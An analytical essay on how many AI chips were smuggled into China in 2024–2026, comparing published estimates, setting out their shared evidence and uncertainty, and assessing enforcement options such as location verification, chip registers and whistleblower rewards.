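Epoch AI's figure is an estimate, but these comparisons treat it as a count. A curve fitted to Epoch AI's interval gives about a 30% chance that smugglers moved fewer than 200,000 chips in 2025. In that case, the 2023 interval contained the true number, though probably near its upper end.

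Checking whether more than 25,000 chips were smuggled in 2025 depends less on anyone's model. Grunewald and Aird gave this a 20% chance. The Supermicro prosecutors describe about 16,000 chips reaching China in two months of 2025, and the Financial Times reports about 24,000 in three. Some of these may be the same chips, but it would be surprising if the total for the whole year was below 25,000. Since the forecast gave this outcome a one in five chance, it is only mild evidence against the forecast.

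The miss looks even larger because the forecast assumed a large-scale smuggling attempt and no new countermeasures. Without those assumptions, the forecast for 2025 would have been lower.

The most likely mistake was in the estimated size of orders. Grunewald and Aird expected front companies to order few enough chips to stay out of the news, with a central estimate of about 7,700 a year each. The company at the centre of the Supermicro case allegedly bought about 80,000 chips over roughly two years, and Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 in under three. If both were fronts, each bought several times as many chips a year as the model's typical front. Both made the news, but only after they had taken delivery.

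Some of the 2023 forecasts held up better, including the one for Nvidia's output. Grunewald and Aird also gave a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of it exceeding 25,000 chips, and the Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Their estimate of hundreds of chips for 2023 has not been tested because later studies start with 2024.

The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 came from the same model, less than three weeks apart, so they were bound to be wrong in the same direction, and their misses shouldn't count as two separate failures. Both were made when there was almost no evidence about real smuggling. Later estimates start from court cases and sellers, so there is no good reason to assume that they are too low by the same factor.

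### Why agreement between the later studies is weak evidence

Epoch AI describes its results as fairly close to those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, and correctly notes that each study's median falls inside the others' intervals. This is likely when the intervals are wide. The Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates still imply quite different levels of uncertainty. For 2025, a curve fitted to Epoch AI's results in H100e gives about a 43% chance that the true number lies outside ChinaTalk's 90% interval, mostly above it, whereas ChinaTalk's interval implies a 10% chance.

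The agreement is also partly built in, because the studies use much of the same evidence:

| Evidence | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press counts of sellers in 2024 | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Financial Times report on $1 billion in sales | No | Yes | Yes |
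| Supermicro charges | No | Yes | Yes |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and its entries are marked "indirectly" where the evidence came from that estimate. The studies also share contributors. Grunewald co-wrote the 2023 papers and the 2025 one, and Epoch AI thanks him, Tim Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for their feedback. These overlaps make it less likely that one group would catch an error that another had missed, though they aren't improper, since few people work on the subject and expert comments usually improve a study.

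If the range for chips sold per seller were three times too high, Grunewald and Fist's estimate from sellers would fall by two-thirds, and ChinaTalk's would lose much of its basis. Epoch AI's combined estimate would fall by roughly 30%, because it gives more weight to known cases. All three estimates would have been wrong, and comparing them would not have revealed the error because they agreed.

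Correlated errors also limit how much averaging studies narrows the range. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 spans a factor of about 6.7. If two estimates had intervals that wide and their errors were independent, the average of their logarithms would have an interval spanning a factor of 3.9. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the factor would be 6.1, only slightly narrower than for a single study. The 0.8 is invented, but because the studies share so much evidence, a high correlation seems more realistic than zero.

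Even rough evidence from outside this family of studies is more useful for checking them. The customs gap and the repair shops both make a total of only a few thousand chips hard to believe. The official Chinese capacity figure implies less smuggling than the other studies. It leaves room for 240,000 smuggled H100e, just under the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

Grunewald wrote in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (November 2026) that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's central estimates give a similar share, about 52%. This agreement does little to confirm the smuggling estimate, because most of the combined amount is remote access. Halving ChinaTalk's smuggling figure would lower the combined share only to about 48%.

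### What governments have said

No government appears to have published an estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In February 2026, American export enforcement officials acknowledged to Congress that AI chips were being smuggled abroad, according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* (2026).

The closest thing to an official number comes from a November 2026 statement on Megaspeed, in which the US Justice and Commerce Departments put the smuggling alleged in recent prosecutions at "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". At the average price in the Supermicro case, each billion dollars would buy about 32,000 chips. But the phrase covers only what prosecutors have alleged in six investigations, with no allowance for undetected smuggling. The Supermicro case alone accounts for $2.5 billion, so the statement adds little to the list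 of cases that Epoch AI already used.

Politicians also tend to use that case to show the scale of the problem. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, Moolenaar told a congressional hearing that it would be the largest export control violation in American history. He may well be right, but the size of the largest known case is a poor guide to the total number of chips smuggled.

Officials have given numbers on related questions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, as Zafar reported in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The government has intelligence that private analysts lack, so it may have a similar estimate for smuggling that it keeps secret, but it may also not know how many chips are smuggled.

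BIS's own records of cases could be incomplete. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quoted a source saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", and reported that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. If that is accurate, BIS could have suspected far more smuggling than reached a court. Analysts would then have reason to assume a lower detection rate for these years, which would raise their estimates of the total smuggled.

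### The forecast for 2026

Grunewald forecasts that the equivalent of 20,000 B300s will be smuggled in 2026, with a range of 2,000 to 100,000. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100e, so the central figure is about 50,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's median for 2025. Grunewald's range barely overlaps with Epoch AI's. Unless Epoch AI's 2025 figure is far too high, the forecast implies that smuggling collapsed within a year.

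Epoch AI was less definite in April. It gave no forecast, but thought that the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling and that looser American rules might reduce demand for smuggled chips.

The looser rules probably had little effect in the first half of the year, when few licensed chips reached China. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), Kessler testified in July that BIS had refused to authorise some orders. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips before it stopped shipping, which would be about 77,000 chips at about $31,000 each. That is more computing power than Grunewald expected smugglers to bring in all year.

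Gray-market prices fit the forecast better. In November, some dealers were asking $3.4 million for an eight-chip B300 server, which suggests that few were reaching China. At that price, 20,000 B300s would cost $8.5 billion, less than half of what China had spent on H20s by April 2025. The top of the range, 100,000 B300s, would cost over $42 billion. That many is plausible only if most buyers paid far less than the November asking price.

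China's official computing capacity, by contrast, suggests that smuggling may have exceeded the forecast. Capacity grew by about 600,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, when licensed imports were minimal. Smuggling at the forecast rate would have supplied only about 25,000 H100e, or 4% of that growth. Chinese-made chips and hardware bought earlier would have to account for nearly all the rest. That is possible, especially if officials also started counting more facilities, but it would be a lot of capacity to come from those sources.

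Known cases cannot yet show whether the forecast was right. In the Taiwanese prosecution over B300 servers, about 600 chips allegedly reached China, which would be nearly a third of the forecast's lower end if all of them arrived in 2026. Bloomberg's report of Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre is also evidence of smuggling, but nobody has published how many there are or when they arrived. Prosecutors took more than two years to bring charges over the scheme that Supermicro employees allegedly began in 2023, so until about 2028, a low count of cases from 2026 would be only weak evidence that few chips were smuggled that year.

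## How should policymakers use a range this wide?

Officials have to set budgets and rules years before court cases can show how many chips were smuggled. A wide range can still be enough for those choices, because many decisions depend only on whether the number is above or below some threshold.

### Choosing a threshold

CNAS (2023) asked how many smuggled chips would be too many. Grunewald and Aird used 25,000 a year as their threshold, at a time when a leading AI laboratory had tens of thousands of chips. If an estimate is lognormal, with median m and the spread defined in the last section, the chance that the true number exceeds a threshold T is:

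chance = Φ(ln(m/T) ÷ spread)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For example, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 has a median of 480,000 H100e and a spread of 0.58, so for a threshold of 850,000 the formula gives Φ(−0.98), or about 16%.

The 2023 threshold is too low for 2026. The 25,000 chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 were A100s, equal to only about 7,900 H100e. If the threshold had grown as fast as the computing power of chips sold, 2.5 times a year for three years, it would now be about 120,000 H100e. That is close to the 128,000 H100e that Nick Corvino estimated all of China's laboratories need for training.

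The next table gives the chance that smuggling exceeds each of four thresholds, using Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024, Epoch AI's for 2025 and Grunewald's forecast for 2026. The calculation treats Grunewald's range as a 90% interval and uses a separate curve on each side of his central figure.

| Threshold (H100e) | Equivalent to | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,900 | The 2023 threshold | 99% | Over 99% | 91% |
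| 37,500 | Tencent's rental deal in Japan | 81% | Over 99% | 58% |
| 120,000 | The 2023 threshold, scaled up | 45% | 99% | 19% |
| 850,000 | CoreWeave's chips at the end of 2025 | 4% | 16% | Under 1% |

Smuggling exceeds the old threshold in all three estimates, so that threshold no longer helps policymakers make decisions. With a threshold of 120,000 H100e, smugglers almost certainly exceed it in 2025 but are unlikely to in 2026. Officials should choose a threshold before they see the probabilities, because people can usually find one that supports sounding alarmed or relaxed.

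A yearly threshold is also an imperfect guide to what a laboratory could do. Laboratories train on all the chips they have accumulated, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock at the end of 2025 was almost certainly above 120,000 H100e. But those chips would equip a leading laboratory only if one buyer had most of them, and many Chinese dealers sell a few hundred at a time.

### Which decisions depend on the number

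If a measure costs C dollars a year, stops a share s of smuggling, and brings a benefit of v dollars for each H100e it keeps out of China, it is worth its cost when more than C ÷ (s × v) H100e would otherwise be smuggled each year.

If that break-even number is below the bottom of the range, the measure is worthwhile at any value in the range. For example, software that checks a chip's location might cost less than $1 million. If it stopped 5% of smuggling, and each H100e kept out were worth $10,000, it would break even at 2,000 smuggled H100e, which is below the 5,000 at the bottom of Grunewald's range for 2026.

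Other decisions depend on where in the range the true figure falls. Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to raise BIS's annual budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested for 2026. If the extra $122 million stopped 10% of smuggling, it would break even if total smuggling were 122,000 H100e a year. The increase would have been a good investment at any level in Epoch AI's range for 2025, but probably a bad one at the level forecast for 2026. This calculation counts only the benefit of keeping chips out, not revenue from penalties. Grunewald and Fist also argue that several cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. If so, the increase might pay for itself at any level of smuggling.

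If the harm grows in proportion to the number of chips, policymakers should use the mean, even though the true number will usually be below it. The top of the range matters most when the harm comes mainly from an extreme outcome, such as one military programme assembling a very large cluster, but analysts know least about that part of the range.

### A worked example

One hypothetical example is a programme of inspections in Southeast Asia. The figures are invented, but the range is meant to be realistic for an official who cannot tell whether next year will be closer to Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 or Grunewald's forecast for 2026.

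- Smuggling without the programme: a median of 150,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 15,000 to 1.5 million
- Cost: $600 million a year, of which $200 million pays for inspectors and $400 million is the cost of delays and paperwork to lawful buyers
- Effect: the programme stops 30% of smuggling
- Benefit: $10,000 for each H100e kept out of China

The programme breaks even at 200,000 H100e.

| Smuggling without the programme | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
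|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (bottom of the interval) | $45 million | −$555 million |
| 150,000 (median) | $450 million | −$150 million |
| 400,000 (mean) | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
| 1.5 million (top of the interval) | $4.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

On average the programme comes out $600 million ahead, because its losses can never exceed $600 million while its gains can run into billions. There is still a 58% chance that it would cost more than it was worth, so an official who looked only at the median would reject it. An official who wanted to avoid the largest possible mistake would adopt it, since wrongly rejecting it could cost far more than wrongly adopting it.

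The same example shows what better information is worth. If officials could learn the exact number in advance, they would cancel the programme whenever the number was below 200,000. That would save about $360 million on average in the 58% of cases where it applies, so the information is worth about $210 million. No study of smuggling would be that good, but a much weaker one would still be valuable:

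| 90% interval after the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|
| Top 30 times the bottom | $100 million |
| Top 6 times the bottom | $185 million |
| Exact number known | $210 million |

Before the study, the top of the interval is 100 times the bottom. Reducing that ratio to 30 provides nearly half the value of perfect knowledge, although the range would still look too wide to be useful.

Waiting a year for the study would give up the programme's average gain of $600 million. Unless the programme is expensive to set up or hard to cancel, it is better to start it, run the study at the same time, and stop if the number of smuggled chips turns out to be low.

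### Smuggling's share of China's computing power

Politicians usually care less about the number of smuggled chips than about how much the chips add to China's computing capacity. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. They say this range assumes that the true number of chips is close to their median, but that cannot be right, because the share should then be fairly close to 10%. If China's other sources are held fixed, moving the number of smuggled chips from the bottom of their range to the top raises the share from about 1% to 38%, so uncertainty about smuggling explains nearly all of the published range.

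Epoch AI's estimate covers everything China had by the end of 2025. Its central figure of 660,000 H100e is about a third of China's total, which leaves about 1.34 million from other sources. The table below holds that 1.34 million fixed. The last column adds the roughly 1.03 million H100e that Aqib Zakaria thinks Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | Share of chips in China | Share including rented chips |
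|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 18% | 11% |
| 660,000 | 33% | 22% |
| 1.6 million | 54% | 40% |

At the low end of Epoch AI's range, smuggling is a secondary source of AI computing power that China could partly replace, while at the high end it provides most of the AI computing power in the country. China's AI industry may therefore "depend on" smuggled chips, or smuggling may be marginal, but neither claim is proven.

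Shares of all computing power may understate how much American chips matter for the best models. Grunewald and Fist looked at 22 notable Chinese models whose training hardware was public by 2025 and found that only two used Chinese chips. But the other 20 are weak evidence of smuggling, because China could lawfully buy A800s, H800s and H20s for much of that period.

### Mythical numbers

In his 1971 essay *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, the policy analyst Max Singer examined a claim that heroin addicts in New York City stole $2 billion to $5 billion worth of property a year. The figure came from multiplying an assumed 100,000 addicts by the cost of a daily habit, then allowing for the low prices stolen goods fetch. Singer instead added up what shops, households and pedestrians were losing to all thieves, and found it hard to see how addicts could be stealing more than about half a billion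 dollars a year.

Estimates of chip smuggling resemble the number Singer criticized because they also multiply a few uncertain inputs. His check works for chips too. Nvidia's output and China's official computing capacity both limit how many smuggled chips there can be. These limits make the highest estimates hard to believe but are much less useful for testing the middle of the range.

In *The (Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1984), the economist Peter Reuter argued that inflated drug figures survived because many people had an interest in keeping them high and hardly anyone had an interest in making them accurate. Chip smuggling is only partly similar. Supporters of export controls and agencies that want bigger budgets benefit from a high estimate, but one of the world's richest companies benefited from a low one, so estimates could be wrong in either direction.

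The economist Charles Manski argued in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) that analysts often give policymakers one exact figure that rests on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One of his examples was the official forecast, given without a range, that the American health care law of 2010 would cut the federal deficit by $138 billion. Most studies of chip smuggling do give ranges, but people tend to drop them when they repeat the results.

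Quoting only the median of 140,000 chips for 2024 is misleading, because the true number could easily be a third of that or three times as much. Quoting only the top of the interval is worse, because under the model there is a 95% chance that the true number is lower. Grunewald and Fist's claim of at least 100,000 chips also misleads, because it leaves out the lower part of a range that starts near 10,000. Elsewhere they describe the estimate as a distribution of possible outcomes "rather than a summation of confirmed smuggling cases", and anyone who quotes it should say so too.

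People can also misuse a lack of evidence. Suppose investigators have a 25% chance of detecting any one smuggling scheme. With ten schemes, they would have about a 6% chance of detecting none, so finding nothing would be good evidence against there being that many. But they would have a 56% chance of missing both schemes if there were only two large ones. Finding nothing would then be weak evidence about the number of chips smuggled, since two schemes can move more than 100,000.

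### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia relied on this kind of argument. The company and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter controls, also quotes the company as playing down the security threat from commercial chip sales by comparing it to that from jetliners and pickup trucks.

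On 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem lay further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to server makers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he said he does not believe Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

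The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, which few analysts still doubted, but the written statement includes no estimate of how much, so it should hardly change anyone's range. A more useful detail is that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, yet Megaspeed still imported thousands of Blackwell chips that November. Nvidia's refusal to sell to a company therefore does not necessarily prevent that company from getting Nvidia chips.

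Nvidia has since tightened its procedures. Days before the hearing, it announced larger export control and national security programmes. In *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, Dille (2026) linked the announcement to Huang's coming testimony. The company has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, as well as a board committee on national security and export controls.

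In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, says that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut".

### Stricter enforcement or other channels

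Policymakers do not need a precise estimate to justify stricter enforcement, because smuggling is profitable, penalties have been rare, and the agency responsible is small. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that the government cannot credibly claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China. The detection record also suggests that violations can grow very large before anyone notices. According to Lawfare, an outside research firm, TechInsights, discovered that TSMC had apparently made a Huawei chip. By the time TSMC told the authorities, millions of chips had already reached China.

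That example also supports the opposite view, that smuggling matters less than other channels, because the chips TSMC made were Huawei's own. Chinese companies probably rented more computing power in 2025 than smugglers had ever brought in, and renting was generally lawful until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the exemption to a 2009 advisory opinion, written long before anyone trained large AI models in the cloud. In early 2026, Tang and Tran judged that licensed H200s would also help ease Chinese companies' shortage of computing power in the short term. BIS later approved 879,000 chips. If most had been H200s and had arrived, they would have added more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled through 2025.

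Other channels reduce the benefit of stopping a smuggled chip. In the worked example, suppose that for every ten H100e the inspectors stop, Chinese companies rent another six abroad. The benefit falls from $10,000 to $4,000 for each H100e stopped, and the break-even point rises from 200,000 to 500,000. The programme would then lose about $120 million on average, even though the estimate of smuggling has not changed.

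This argument was stronger at the beginning of 2026 than at the end. The United States now restricts remote access, and Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Enforcement against smuggling becomes more valuable as these other channels narrow, because buyers have fewer ways to replace a chip that inspectors stop. Reopening the channels would make enforcement less valuable, so officials should decide on both together.

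### Checking where chips are

The most direct way to narrow the range is to check where the chips are. In the usual design, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for a distance of at most 150 kilometres. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometres away, and therefore outside China. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner unless someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine. The method works less well near the border, where small network delays could make it unclear whether a chip is in northern Vietnam or southern China.

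Estimates of the cost of location verification differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting up the software and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Part of the difference is probably that CSET recommends a central system with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET thinks such a system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

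Objections to location checks on exported chips come mainly from industry. Nvidia has said it wants no "backdoors", "kill switches" or "spyware" in its chips. The Chip Security Act, the bill that would require these checks, says it does not require kill switches, according to a CAIS Action Fund paper also titled *The Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises an objection that is harder to answer, questioning whether foreign buyers will keep trusting American technology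 if it reports its own location.

Nvidia already has a voluntary version, called Fleet Intelligence, but Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. A company that plans to divert its chips is the least likely to sign up, so results from volunteers would make smuggling look rarer than it is.

### Registers and notification

Location checks are much more informative with a register of chips and their owners. Grunewald and Aird recommended that exporters report their sales of advanced chips to BIS, which would collect the reports in one database. Grunewald and Fist later proposed that companies notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or resold, and thought BIS could require this under its existing powers.

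With a register, analysts could have an interval based on sampling. If the register listed 5 million chips abroad and 95% of them responded to a location check, the 250,000 that did not respond would set an upper limit on smuggling, though most of them may be broken, switched off or cut off from the internet. If inspectors then picked 400 of the 250,000 at random and found 40 missing, that would imply about 25,000 missing chips, with a 95% interval from roughly 19,000 to 33,000. Some may have gone to Russia instead of China, but the range would be far narrower than that of any estimate published so far.

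The inspections have to be unannounced. The committee version of the Chip Security Act accepts "periodic" audits as one method, and Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the Supermicro case, with its alleged dummy servers and swapped stickers, suggests that the concern is serious. The chips inspected also need to be chosen at random. American officials have secretly put trackers in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This helps catch smugglers, but the share of those shipments that reaches China is a poor guide to the share of all chips that does.

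The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has gone part of the way towards a register. Its November 2026 rule requires licences in five countries but exempts American-owned buyers that meet reporting requirements, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS should therefore learn much more about new chips in those countries, though not about chips that arrived earlier or that smugglers buy elsewhere.

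All this reporting takes time and money. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), by experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia, warns that BIS is putting more weight on enforcement while engaging less with industry, which makes compliance harder for honest companies.

### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that BIS collects because of their information, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). In its *Issue Brief*, IAPS expects the programme to pay for itself because the penalties would fund the rewards. IAPS credits a similar programme at the American securities regulator with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

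More tips would reveal more cases but would not by themselves narrow the range, because analysts would not know how much the detection rate had risen. Comparing two lists of cases could help them estimate that rate. Suppose informants report 15 schemes, investigators find 20 without their help, and five schemes are on both lists. The investigators have then found a third of the schemes the informants reported. If they have found the same share of all schemes, there are about 60 in total. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

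The result would be too low if large schemes were more likely to appear on both lists. It would also be a count of schemes, from which analysts would still have to estimate the number of chips. But it would replace the borrowed detection rate, the largest source of uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate from known cases.

### What is law and what is not

| Measure | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
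|---|---|---|
| Location checks | An upper limit on missing chips | Voluntary; chip-tracking requirements are in the defence bill |
| Notification of exports and resales | A record of where new chips went | Partly in force for five countries |
| Full register of chips and owners | A list from which to draw random samples | None exists |
| Rewards for informants | A second list of schemes | Passed the Senate, but not the House |

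The tracking requirements have the best chance of becoming law soon. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which requires businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote within days. Senator Tim Scott, an important supporter, first backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

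The Senate passed the rewards bill unanimously in May (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The rewards bill is not among the three chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld describe in the defence bill.

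Even if Congress acts in December, better data will take time. The committee version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require location checks or another security method. The requirement covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad after it takes effect. If the final law is similar, the first useful figures might be for 2028. Chips already hidden in Chinese data centres would still not be counted, so the ranges for 2024 and 2025 may never get much narrower.
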